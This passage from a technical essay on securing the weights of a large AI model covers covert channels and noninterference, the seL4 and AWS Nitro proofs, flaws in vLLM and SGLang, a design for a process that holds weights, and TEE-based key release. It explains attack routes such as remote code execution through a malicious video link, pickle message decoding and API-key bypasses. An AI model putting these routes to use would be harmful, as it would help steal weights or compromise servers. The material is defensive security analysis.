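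Several monitors running together enforce all of their rules. A layer could therefore use one monitor for load approvals and another for output volume, and reviewers could examine each separately.

### Why secrecy is a different kind of rule

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, which is 0 or 1, and gives a single answer, also 0 or 1. System A ignores the weight and answers at random, so its answer reveals nothing about the weight, and a run can have any of the four combinations of weight and answer. System B returns the weight as its answer, which reveals the weight completely, and only two runs are possible, weight 0 with answer 0 and weight 1 with answer 1. Both are also possible runs of System A, so a monitor that checks one run at a time and accepts everything A does must also accept everything B does.

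Schneider used a general form of this argument to show that secrecy is not a safety property. Whether an answer reveals the weights depends on what the answer would have been with other weights, but the monitor observes only the actual run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as "send nothing after reading the file", but this also forbids harmless behaviour. For example, blocking all output would keep the weights secret but make the model useless.

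In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could use somebody else's program without the program passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Here, the owner of the weights is in the customer's position, and the serving runtime is the program. A program can leak data through files and messages. It can also hide information in the bill, which properly goes to the program's owner, or use what Lampson called covert channels, which were not intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. For a serving runtime, the counterparts of the bill and the load are the number of tokens billed and the time each answer takes. Lampson's remedy was to cut the program off or, where it had to communicate, to let the customer determine what went into each channel. For a language model, that would mean fixing the length and timing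 of every answer, which would make the service considerably slower and less convenient.

Goguen and Meseguer gave secrecy a precise definition in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. If the weights W take the place of the first group and a customer with input x the place of the second, noninterference requires that

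out(W, x) = out(W′, x) for all inputs x and all weights W and W′.

No model worth serving can satisfy this. A trained model would have to answer exactly as it would if its weights were random numbers.

A weaker form of noninterference is attainable. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which information may flow from a secret area to a "downgrader" and from there to the public, but never directly. For weights, the downgrader would be the function that returns answers. A proof of this kind would establish that the customer learns about the weights only through that function, but it would not restrict what the function passes on.

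The missing restriction has to be a limit on quantity. An output of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so it can reveal at most n bits about the weights, provided that timing and other side channels reveal nothing more. A cap on output, such as RAND's 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, is also a safety property, because there is always a specific byte that first exceeds it. A monitor can therefore limit leakage even though it cannot enforce secrecy. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give a related result, "Leakage + Suppression = Constant", which means that a program suppresses whatever part of a secret it does not reveal. Counting bits does not measure how useful the leaked information is to a thief.

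### Whether a right can spread

The automaton for loading takes the approvals as given, but whoever has the right to issue them may be able to pass that right on. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about such chains of delegation, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general method can always determine who could end up with a right.

They took a table of subjects, objects and rights like Anderson's and added a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. They asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

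The proof treats the table as a computer's memory and the commands as its instructions. For any program, one can design commands so that the right appears in a new cell exactly when the program reaches a chosen state. A method that answered the question for every system would therefore also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no method can solve that problem for all programs.

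The result concerns protection systems in general, and particular systems can be much easier to analyze. If nobody can create subjects or objects, the number of possible tables is finite. The running example has three roles and five permissions, which gives 15 cells and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible tables, and a computer can search them in moments. In a company whose staff can keep creating accounts and roles and delegating rights to them, the number of possible tables has no limit.

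A layer can still check each individual grant. One of Schneider's automata does this by letting only holders of a control right over an object give others access to it. But it is hard to predict what access a long series of permitted grants will produce. For the 1 TB model, this is a good reason to fix in advance who may hold the copy and administer permissions, and to leave out delegation.

The designers of seL4, the microkernel that Klein and colleagues verified, also restrict delegation to get a predictable answer. They sort programs and memory into labelled groups, and a policy lists what each group may do to the others. The policy must not allow any group to grant authority to another, and the untrusted program that is running must not control another group. Klein and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no call to the kernel can give a group more authority than the policy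 allows, a property called "authority confinement".

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The first seL4 proof, published in 2009, established functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel permits. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the boot code and the assembly. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years.

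Later proofs took much less effort, because the team could reason about the abstract specification and rely on the first proof to carry the results over to the code. Proving authority confinement and integrity took 7.4 person-months in total. Integrity means that a program can change only what the policy authorises it to change, whatever code it runs. If the policy gives the serving runtime no write access to the memory that holds the load approvals, the runtime cannot alter them.

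Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months. The team also had to change the kernel, because the original scheduler's choice of what to run next could depend on what other programs were doing, which is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. They replaced the scheduler with one that gives each group of programs a turn in a fixed rotation.

Nearly half the effort went into another obstacle: code may settle any choice that its specification leaves open. If the specification lets the kernel set a visible variable to either 0 or 1, code that picks the value according to another program's secret obeys the specification and still leaks the secret. Klein and colleagues therefore had to remove all such visible choices from the specification before they could prove confidentiality. Language models raise the same problem, because a serving runtime usually picks each token at random from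 probabilities that the model calculates. If a specification fixed only those probabilities, a compromised runtime could base its "random" choices on the weights while every single answer looked normal. A proof of confidentiality for the runtime would have to cover its source of randomness too.

By 2014, the team had also shown that the kernel's compiled binary matched the C code, so the guarantee no longer depended on the compiler, though it still depended on the hardware, boot code, hand-written assembly and cache management. The security theorems also assumed that the system was configured to match the policy and that devices could not access memory directly. Confidentiality required disabling all interrupts except the timer's. The proofs covered almost nothing about timing, and Klein and colleagues acknowledged that seL4 had known covert channels that the theorem did not cover.

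These conditions are reasonable for a small, dedicated device but awkward for a machine that serves the 1 TB model, because accelerators normally read and write the host's memory directly. In 2014 the verified versions ran on two generations of ARM processor. The version for Intel's x86 processors was unverified, including its support for hardware that restricts devices' access to memory. The theorems therefore would not have covered a GPU server running that kernel.

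### A verified isolation layer in commercial use

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a comparable proof for a commercial product. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a small program, written in Rust, that runs underneath the company's existing hypervisor and keeps customers' virtual machines apart. By 2026 the program was generally available on every machine with AWS's Graviton5 processor (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*).

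The older Nitro Hypervisor had enforced this isolation since 2017, but it also contained device drivers and business logic. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, that complexity made it much harder to prove correct. So AWS moved the isolation into a separate engine. The hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and when they run, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It has to send requests to the isolation engine, which checks each one and controls the page tables that assign physical memory to each virtual machine. The engine is in effect a mediating layer, but it protects virtual machines, not weights.

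The proof grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 at general release. AWS proved that the verified operations behave as specified, without crashes or memory errors, and that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference with exceptions. If an observer cannot tell two states of the system apart before an operation, it cannot tell them apart afterwards, except through information that a virtual machine has permission to release. Proving that model weights stay confidential would require a theorem of the same form, with the model's answers as the permitted release.

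The proof covers only part of the isolation engine and none of the larger hypervisor above it, so AWS's description of the result as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor is generous. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report in a 2026 conference abstract that the proof covers the operations for managing virtual machines and their power, some utilities, and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They still had to extend it to the management of PCI devices and to the virtual interrupt controller. Server GPUs normally attach to the host as PCI devices, so an AI server would need a part of the proof that is not yet done.

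Like the seL4 proofs, the AWS proof assumes correct hardware, and it also assumes a correct Rust compiler. AWS uses a design rule to guard against leaks through shared processor parts. Its *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that different customers' machines never share a core or its nearest caches. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) claims that confidentiality extends to AI accelerators "by design", which is weaker evidence than a theorem.

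All of this information comes from AWS, the maker. Saidi wrote that AWS planned to make the source code and proofs available for independent review. Isabelle/HOL has already checked the reasoning, so outside reviewers could help most by checking whether the specification describes what customers need and whether the assumptions hold on real machines.

Proofs for research prototypes often cover less. *ACE (2025)* describes an open-source isolation layer for embedded RISC-V processors, with a proof that a core part of its code is memory-safe. Memory safety rules out errors such as writing past the end of a buffer, but a memory-safe program can still give the weights to an unauthorized person.

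### Which parts of a layer over weights people could prove

The policy decision is the easiest part to verify. The loading automaton has two states, and even a realistic set of rules would be short compared with a kernel. Languages for writing such rules already exist. Wu and colleagues describe Cedar, which denies requests by default and has a formal model for analysing what a set of policies permits. A proof would show that each decision follows from the rules and the approvals, but not that the people who gave the approvals were honest or well informed.

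The release of decryption keys is also a plausible candidate for formal verification. The code has to check a signature, compare a description of the requesting software with an approved list, and release a key or refuse. Some of the cryptography can already be verified. *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports that simplified assembly code made it possible to verify a widely used method of encrypting stored data. The code that receives and interprets network requests would also need to be verified, because attackers can choose its input.

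Memory isolation on the host is harder to prove, but the seL4 and AWS projects show that a well-funded team can do it. Both proofs are weakest on device access: the seL4 theorems assumed that devices would not break isolation, and AWS had not yet finished that part of its proof. A layer that controls access to weights must cover devices, because the weights have to reach an accelerator.

Accelerator drivers are probably too large to verify formally. The original seL4 correctness proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, a driver of one million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. The estimate is crude because the parts of a microkernel are unusually entangled and proof tools have improved. But even a tenfold improvement would leave about 230 person-years of work, and every new version of the driver would need more proof work. AWS separated its hypervisor's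 isolation code from the drivers rather than try to verify the drivers before launch.

Compilers are also large, but a developer may not need to prove them correct. The seL4 team checked the compiled kernel against its source, so they didn't have to rely on the compiler being correct for that program. Doing the same for a model would mean checking each program that runs on the accelerator, and rechecking it whenever engineers tune it for speed.

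The full serving runtime is the worst candidate for a proof. It is large and constantly changing, and its specification would be hard to write. The specification for memory isolation is roughly that one virtual machine cannot read or change another's memory. A specification for a runtime that holds readable weights would have to distinguish legitimate answers from answers that leak the weights, and both are text. A more practical approach is to leave the runtime unproved and deny it access to the weights, as AWS did when it denied its hypervisor access to customers' memory. This is harder for weights because the runtime normally loads them itself.

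## Placing a layer between the weights and the serving software

A layer that prevents the serving runtime from reading the weights must also account for everything else that can read them between storage and the accelerator.

### From storage to the accelerator

Ling-2.6-1T is a real model of almost exactly the size in the running example, with about one trillion parameters in an 8-bit format. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) gives timings for starting it on eight GPUs with SGLang, an open-source serving engine similar to vLLM. Start-up took about 527 seconds, and loading the weights from a local solid-state drive accounted for 495 of them. SGLang and vLLM follow much the same steps:

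1. An operator starts the engine and tells it where the weight files are. If they are in remote storage, the engine also needs credentials. Ling-2.6-1T has 161 files.
2. The engine starts a worker process for each GPU. The worker prepares the GPU and builds the model's structure.
3. Each worker reads its share of the files, about 120 GB, into the host's memory and interprets the file format. The operating system may keep its own copy of recently read data.
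4. The worker selects the part of each matrix that belongs on its GPU and arranges the numbers as the GPU's code expects. The driver copies them into accelerator memory.
5. The worker runs the model on dummy inputs to see how much memory is left. It reserves the rest for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The engine then accepts requests.

A running engine can also receive new weights without restarting. Developers need this for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a training program adjusts the weights, and the serving engine switches to the new version. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares several methods for a one-trillion-parameter model. Going through disk takes several minutes, broadcasting over the network takes about 50 seconds, and writing directly from one machine's accelerator memory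 to another's takes about 7 seconds. An attacker who controlled both ends of such a direct link could presumably move weights out of an accelerator at a similar speed.

### What can read the weights on the way

| Component | How it can read the weights |
|---|---|
| Storage credentials | Whoever holds them can download the files |
| Loader | It reads every file in full, and may run code supplied with the model |
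| Runtime worker | The weights are ordinary data in the process, open to every library and plugin in it |
| Host operating system and administrator | They can read the memory of any process, including cached files |
| Accelerator driver | It assigns accelerator memory and can map it into another process |
| Debugging tools | They inspect a running process or save its memory after a crash |
| Direct memory access | Network cards and other GPUs can read accelerator memory without involving the processor |
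| Saved process images | They can contain everything the engine held in memory |
| Training checkpoints and backups | They are complete copies, often on other systems |

According to vLLM's *Security*, one way of running vLLM across several machines copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to every worker. These variables often include cloud storage keys. A key that an operator gave only to the main process would therefore reach every GPU machine, where other software running under the same account might read it. Operators can exclude variables by name, but vLLM copies them unless told otherwise, so the default is not fail-safe.

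Direct memory access between GPUs is a normal feature of large systems. NVIDIA's *Component Layers* describes a facility that lets a set of GPUs, even in different machines, read and write each other's memory. NVIDIA also offers snapshots, which save a running engine so it can restart quickly. *Shadow Engine Failover* explains that a snapshot captures an image of the process. Unless the tool leaves the weights out, the snapshot file contains another copy of them that needs protection.

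Backups are easy to overlook because they are outside the serving system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for protecting weights during inference and notes that insecure backups could defeat it.

### Serious flaws in serving engines

The runtime is more exposed than anything else in the table, because it processes text, images and video from strangers. Several flaws published in 2026 let attackers run their own code on the server, which in the usual arrangement also lets them read the weights.

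Orca Security, a cloud security company, reports that a flaw in vLLM let an attacker without an account take over a server using only a link to a malicious video. The flaw combined a memory error with information leaked through log files, and it had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to OX Security, it affected any organisation that used vLLM to offer a video model to users. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, and nobody had publicly confirmed an attack when Orca wrote its account.

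SGLang had two similar flaws in how its components exchange messages. It decoded the messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it, without checking who had sent them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) gives one of these flaws a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reports that version 0.5.10 fixed both, along with a third in a script for replaying crash records. It advised the maintainers to avoid pickle altogether. It also reported the same mistake in another part of SGLang, a backup system for models that spread their work over many GPUs. Attackers could reach these flaws only where an operator had turned on the affected feature and left it open to the network.

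Other flaws gave an attacker control while the model was loading, before there were any requests to check. Many published models come with Python code, and vLLM has a setting that forbids running it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that vLLM ran some of this code without checking the setting. Version 0.14.0 fixed that path. But two files for particular models had permission to run such code hard-coded, so it could run even when the operator had forbidden it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* lists versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 as affected. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes this as an incomplete fix of the earlier flaw and of another from 2025. As Zhang and colleagues had found in the Linux kernel, some paths to a sensitive operation lacked the check.

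Another loading check used Python's "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimised mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) reports that an attacker could exploit this by publishing a malicious model, and that version 0.22.0 fixed it.

Another flaw let senders query the model without an API key. vLLM checked for a key only at certain web addresses, and it worked out the requested address partly from a field that the sender controls. A sender could therefore make vLLM skip the check for a request that still reached a protected function. According to CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)*, a source-code audit by X41 found the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.1. It was present from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*. Garfinkel and Watson found the same gap between check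 and use in system-call wrappers.

The number of flaws partly reflects how closely researchers examine popular open-source projects, and several of the flaws affected only optional features. Large AI companies may run private engines with fewer flaws, or with flaws that nobody publishes. Even so, developers keep adding features, and similar mistakes have appeared in new code after earlier ones were fixed. An owner of valuable weights should expect an attacker to control the runtime at some point.

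### Why the runtime needs readable weights

Ordinary encryption can't hide the weights from the runtime during inference, because multiplying by encrypted weights gives meaningless results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat full decryption as a requirement for inference.

Homomorphic encryption lets a program add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

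Secret sharing divides each weight between two servers instead. Suppose a weight is 37 and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. One server gets a random number, say 82, and the other gets 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, whose last two digits are 37. Neither number alone reveals anything about the weight. To multiply the weight by 2, each server doubles its own number, giving 64 and 10, which add up to 74, twice the original weight.

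Multiplying by a public number is the easy case. If the customer's input is also secret, the servers have to exchange messages or use random numbers prepared in advance, and steps other than addition and multiplication take still more work. Each server's share is at least as large as the original, so the 1 TB model would need at least 2 TB in total. The protection ends if the two servers cooperate, because together they can rebuild every weight.

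Recent measurements come mostly from systems that protect the customer's questions. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) present a protocol that is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the best earlier system. It handles the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a size that earlier work did not support, and the customer stores 179 MB instead of 140 GB. The protocol's two servers do no more work than ordinary inference takes.

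However, this protocol is for models whose weights anyone may download. It hides the questions, but not the weights, from the servers, so its speed is not evidence that computing with secret weights has become fast. The largest model in those results is also only 7 percent of the size of the running example.

Hardware isolation adds much less overhead. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) describes other privacy techniques as either reducing the quality of answers or running several orders of magnitude slower. In its prototype, which used a TEE on one GPU, isolation reduced throughput by 22 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model but by only 0.3 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over different batch sizes. The weights are still readable inside the TEE, where the inference server handles them.

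For a model of this size, some component therefore has to hold readable weights. Designers have to choose which component holds them and which requests the other components may make to it.

### Four places for the layer

| Placement | Query | Load | Copy | Modify | Main path that remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API gateway | Yes | No | No | Only through the API | Any route to the runtime, host or files that avoids the gateway |
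| Storage broker | No | Yes | No, once it releases the files | Stored files only | The runtime's memory |
| Weight-holding process | Only for the runtime as a whole | Yes | Yes, against the runtime | Yes, against the runtime | The operating system, driver and devices beneath it |
| Boundary below the operating system | No | Yes, if it checks what starts | Yes, against the host | Yes, against the host | Any flawed software inside the boundary |

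None of these placements restricts the fifth permission, to administer, so each needs separate protection against its own administrators.

An API gateway is already standard, and it suits the query permission because it can identify the customer making each request. It can't restrict requests that reach the runtime by another route. vLLM's own API key can't replace a gateway, because many of the server's functions don't require the key. One of these, intended for Amazon's SageMaker service, handles the same queries as the protected functions. Another updates the model's weights, so anyone who can reach the server may be able to modify the model. vLLM recommends putting a proxy in front of the server that allows requests only to listed functions.

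SGLang is stricter and refuses weight updates unless the operator has set a separate administrator key. The ordinary API key does not unlock them. A related project, SGLang-Omni, accepts them without a key by default, according to SGLang's *RL Admin Control*. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running engines on many machines, weight updates go directly to a worker, according to NVIDIA. They bypass the front end that customers use, so they would not pass through a gateway placed there.

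Network isolation can close some of these routes. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at University Hospital Bonn that runs vLLM on an internal network with no route to the outside. Firewall rules on the host enforce this, and the system shuts down its containers if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the software inside. It is meant to protect patient data rather than the model's weights, which are public, but the same isolation would make it harder to send secret weights out. The system passed its automated tests and detected no breach in a one-week pilot, though a week without a detected breach is little evidence of how well it would withstand a skilled attacker.

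A storage broker controls access to the weight files rather than the questions sent to the model. When a machine requests the weights, the broker checks the machine's identity and approval, records the request and sends the files. Cloud storage with access rules already works roughly this way. The broker can limit the 1 TB model to eight approved machines and block unapproved changes to the stored files. But it is involved only for the minutes it takes to load the weights. The runtime then holds them for weeks, and the broker cannot monitor how it uses them. Encrypting the files and releasing the key only to approved software strengthens the loading check, but that software still ends up with readable weights.

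A weight-holding process computes answers on request without sharing the weights. Two existing systems look similar but are designed for fast crash recovery. In LMSYS's Weight Cache Daemon, a separate process on each GPU loads the weights and keeps them in memory. When SGLang restarts, it maps the same memory into its own process, which cuts loading time from about 495 seconds to 0.63. NVIDIA's *Restore LLM Inference Capacity in Seconds with Shadow Engine Recovery* describes a comparable service, available as a preview. In NVIDIA's test, the service and a standby engine together cut recovery time from 283 seconds to 7.3.

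Neither system stops the runtime from copying the weights, because the runtime can read the mapped memory directly. NVIDIA's service maps the weights as read-only, which helps to prevent changes, but after start-up it is "not involved in any subsequent access". The LMSYS daemon checks that the engine's configuration matches the stored weights, which prevents wrong answers but not theft. If they don't match, an engine that connected to a running daemon loads the weights from disk, so it still needs access to the files. Engines also keep running if the daemon crashes, because they still hold the memory. This improves reliability, but an owner cannot withdraw the weights by stopping the daemon. LMSYS lists security hardening as future work.

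A boundary below the operating system protects the weights from the host and its administrator. Hardware creates a trusted execution environment (TEE) around either a whole virtual machine or a smaller program, and disables debugging tools inside it. The major cloud companies already sell TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a TEE around a whole virtual machine includes an operating system and its services, which give attackers more to exploit. If the machine also contains all of vLLM, an attacker could still use a malicious video link to get the weights, because the vulnerable code would be inside the TEE with them.

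The reference design puts less inside the TEE. A program there decrypts the weights, loads the model and runs it, and communicates with the host only through one predefined channel. The design thus combines a process that holds the weights and keeps them from the runtime with a boundary beneath it that keeps them from the host.

### A process that only runs batches

vLLM already has a natural place to separate the two. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three main kinds of process. An API server handles requests and turns text into tokens. An engine core decides which requests to process next. Each GPU has a worker that loads the weights and runs the model. The engine core sends the workers batches and gets tokens back, so neither it nor the API server needs the weights to do its job.

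The worker could therefore become the weight holder, and everything else could stay in the untrusted runtime. The following interface is a sketch, not an existing product:

| Operation | The runtime sends | The holder returns | The holder checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Model name and signed approval | A session number | That the approval is valid for this model and machine |
| Run batch | For each request: new tokens, cache positions and sampling settings | One token for each request | That every value is within its permitted range |
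| Release | A request number | Confirmation | That the request belongs to this session |
| Attach adapter | Adapter name and signed approval | An adapter number | That the approval is valid and the file is unaltered |
| Unload | A session number | Confirmation, after clearing the memory | Nothing more, since stopping is always allowed |

The list has no operation for reading a weight, saving the model or running the caller's code. By contrast, vLLM's development mode has a function that executes arbitrary commands on the engine, and vLLM's developers warn against enabling it in production.

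For the 1 TB model, eight holders start on one machine, one for each GPU. The runtime passes the operator's approval to each holder, which checks it and loads 125 GB of the weights. The runtime has no permission to read the weight files and no access to the GPUs, since with GPU access it could request the memory directly from the driver.

Suppose 64 customers are waiting for their next word. The runtime sends one batch containing the latest token of each conversation and the location of that conversation's earlier results in the cache. The holders run the model and return 64 tokens, which take up 256 bytes at four bytes each. The runtime turns the tokens into text, passes it on, and sends the next batch.

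An attacker who takes over the runtime can still query the model, read customers' conversations and stop the service. They can't request the weights, because no operation returns them. To get the weights, the attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the holder, or in the operating system or driver below it, or infer information about them from the model's answers.

The sketch leaves the query permission incomplete. The holder receives all requests from the same runtime, so it depends on the runtime to identify the customer. The gateway could sign each request and the holder could verify the signature, but then the holder would also have to track customers.

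The holder has to compare each cache position with the limits of the cache, because the weights and the KV cache share the accelerator's memory. If the holder accepted a position outside the cache, the GPU might treat weights as cached results and use them in an answer. Saltzer and Schroeder's simple machine made the same kind of check when it compared each address with a base and a bound.

This design's largest weakness is the size of the holder. A vLLM worker contains most of the code that runs the model, along with general-purpose libraries and the GPU programs. NVIDIA's memory service can be small because it does no calculations. A holder that runs batches would be smaller than the whole runtime, but still far too large to prove correct with current methods.

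Designers could make the program smaller by supporting only one model. vLLM supports more than 50 types of model, each with its own start-up logic, and a company that serves a single model needs only one of them. The holder could also refuse plugins, pickle files and code supplied with a model, which would remove the source of several of the flaws above. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed program of this kind could serve many models and would rarely need to change. That would reduce the work of reviewing it, but supporting many models would make the program larger.

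### What the separation costs

The added delay is probably small, because vLLM already divides this work between processes to make serving faster. The vLLM project reports that an H100 GPU can complete one step of an 8-billion-parameter model in about 5 milliseconds. If the holder's checks added 0.1 milliseconds, each step would take 2 percent longer. Larger models usually take longer per step, so the same delay would matter less. Keeping the weights with the holder also avoids reloading 1 TB when the runtime crashes, which is the benefit LMSYS and NVIDIA were looking for.

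Batching can continue as before, because the runtime still decides which requests go together. Newer techniques that change how the model itself runs are harder to support. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. The "run batch" operation would have to accept several proposed tokens and return the ones that passed. Every such improvement needs a change to the holder and another security review, so a company would get new features later than its competitors.

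Some features can stay mostly outside the layer. For example, vLLM can restrict answers to a fixed format, such as valid program code. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that separate libraries determine which tokens the format allows at each step and record them as a string of ones and zeros. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the string takes 12.5 kilobytes per request. The runtime could run those libraries and send the layer only the string, which would keep their code away from the weights.

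Some customers want the model's scores for every possible next token, but returning these is riskier than returning only the chosen token. The scores reveal far more about the weights, and at four bytes per score, a batch of 64 would return 25.6 megabytes per step instead of 256 bytes.

Fine-tuning is harder to support. The holder would need an operation that takes training examples, calculates the weight updates and applies them without returning them. It would also need memory for the training software's records, which can exceed the size of the weights. Reinforcement learning also requires frequent updates. A direct transfer of one trillion parameters takes about 7 seconds, but the holder should verify the new weights before using them. If each of the eight holders can check 5 GB per second, verifying its 125 GB takes 25 seconds, more than three times as long as the transfer.

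Interpretability research loses the most. Researchers want to read a model's activations as it runs, and change them to see the effect. But if they could choose the inputs to a layer and read its exact outputs, they could calculate its weights from enough pairs. The holder could instead run a fixed set of reviewed analyses and return summaries. That would suit routine measurements but not open-ended work, because researchers often don't know in advance what they need to calculate. A company might give researchers a separate isolated system, like RAND's guarded room, but it would then have to defend that system too.

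### Permissions for parts of a model

The permissions so far apply to a whole model, but a company may want to give some users access to more of the model's abilities than others. The simplest way is to train separate versions. The company could offer a version without advanced biology to everyone and keep the full version on a few closely guarded machines. Because the versions are separate files, the layer can apply different load and copy rules to each, and a thief who steals the public version does not get the full one. Serving both requires another 1 TB of weights and a second set of accelerators, and each set runs smaller batches.

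An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. Adapters are a cheaper option because many can share the same base model, and each customer can have one trained on their own data. The holder can then require a separate approval for each adapter and refuse requests that name another customer's. This works only if the holder can tell whose request it is, so it again needs signed requests from the gateway. vLLM does not isolate customers who share a server, and its developers describe loading adapters while the engine runs as "not a secure operation" that only trusted administrators should perform. Adapters also do not make the base weights any less exposed.

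Developers can also train a model to withhold an ability unless the prompt contains a secret key. The gateway adds the key for approved customers, and for everyone else the model behaves as though it lacked the ability. This needs no extra machines, but the ability and the response to the key are both still in the weights. Someone with a copy could fine-tune the model until it no longer required the key.

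## Releasing the decryption key only to approved software

A storage broker should send the weights only to machines that run approved software, but an attacker who controls a machine can make it report whatever the broker expects. Many designs therefore encrypt the weights and use special hardware to identify the software requesting the key. The encrypted files can stay in ordinary storage because they are useless without that key.

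### Isolation, measurement and attestation

Hardware prevents even a machine's operating system and administrator from reading the memory of a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE that contains a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel and AMD's technologies give each confidential virtual machine its own temporary encryption key, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). A circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data when the virtual machine writes it to memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data.

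Isolation alone doesn't protect the weights, because an attacker can run a malicious program in a TEE too. The owner has to know which program is inside. A measurement is a hash of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit of it. To measure a whole start-up sequence, the machine chains the hashes together. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the components in the order in which they start, and H is the hash function, then

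mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)),

where ‖ joins two strings and m₀ is a fixed starting value. The machine measures each component before running it, so a malicious component cannot leave itself out of the chain, and later components cannot undo the record. With the SHA-384 hash function the result is 48 bytes long, however large the software is.

An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that contains the measurement of the software in a TEE. The manufacturer certifies the signing key, so someone can check the statement remotely without trusting the machine's administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this works only if the signing key has not leaked and the hardware measures the software correctly.

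This kind of measurement describes the software as it was at startup. If an attacker takes over the serving runtime a week later with a malicious request, the measurement stays the same.

### The key release, step by step

Before any machine starts, the owner encrypts the 1 TB of weights with a data key, typically 32 bytes long. The owner then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with another key that stays inside a key management service (KMS), which holds keys and uses or releases them only under stated rules. With this arrangement, called envelope encryption, the KMS handles a few bytes instead of a terabyte, and the owner can store the wrapped data key next to the weights.

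The size of the weights still affects how the owner encrypts them, because ciphers can safely process only a limited amount of data. AES-GCM, a common choice, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so the owner has to split the 1 TB model into at least 15 pieces.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host that carries the TEE's messages. The exchange below follows their reference design, and each step is listed with the attacks it must withstand.

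1. **The host passes the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key to the TEE.** It could pass altered files instead. AES-GCM adds a check value to each piece, so the TEE detects the change. The host could also pass an older model with that model's own wrapped key. The check values would be correct, so the program in the TEE also has to verify which model it is loading.

2. **The TEE opens an encrypted connection to the KMS through the host.** The host could pose as the KMS, so the program has to check the KMS's certificate. If it fails to, the host can read and change the messages that follow, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a potentially devastating attack. Replaying a recorded connection achieves nothing, because each connection uses new keys.

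3. **The TEE creates a one-time key pair and sends the KMS an attestation containing the public key.** A forged attestation would let a malicious program pass as the approved one, but the attacker cannot produce the hardware's signature. Nor can the attacker insert a different public key into a genuine attestation, because the signature covers it. A replayed attestation has a valid signature, but the KMS will encrypt its reply to the old public key, and the matching private key never left the original TEE. If an attacker later extracts that private key, however, the stale attestation becomes useful. Many designs prevent this with a nonce, a random number that the KMS sends first and that the hardware includes in the signed statement.

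4. **The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with its approved list.** A mistake in this code can let a malicious program through. The KMS also has to reject a TEE in debug mode. Its attestation is genuine, but an attacker can inspect the memory.

5. **The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back.** A stolen or replayed reply is useless to anyone without the private key. A forged reply is a different problem, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key. An attacker who could insert one might supply a data key of their own, together with weights of their own, and the TEE would then serve a model that the owner never approved. The authenticated connection from step 2 prevents this, and a signature on the weights would provide a further safeguard.

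6. **The TEE recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.** From here, the secrecy of the weights depends on the software inside the TEE and on how well the accelerator protects its own memory.

### Why running approved software replaces knowing a key

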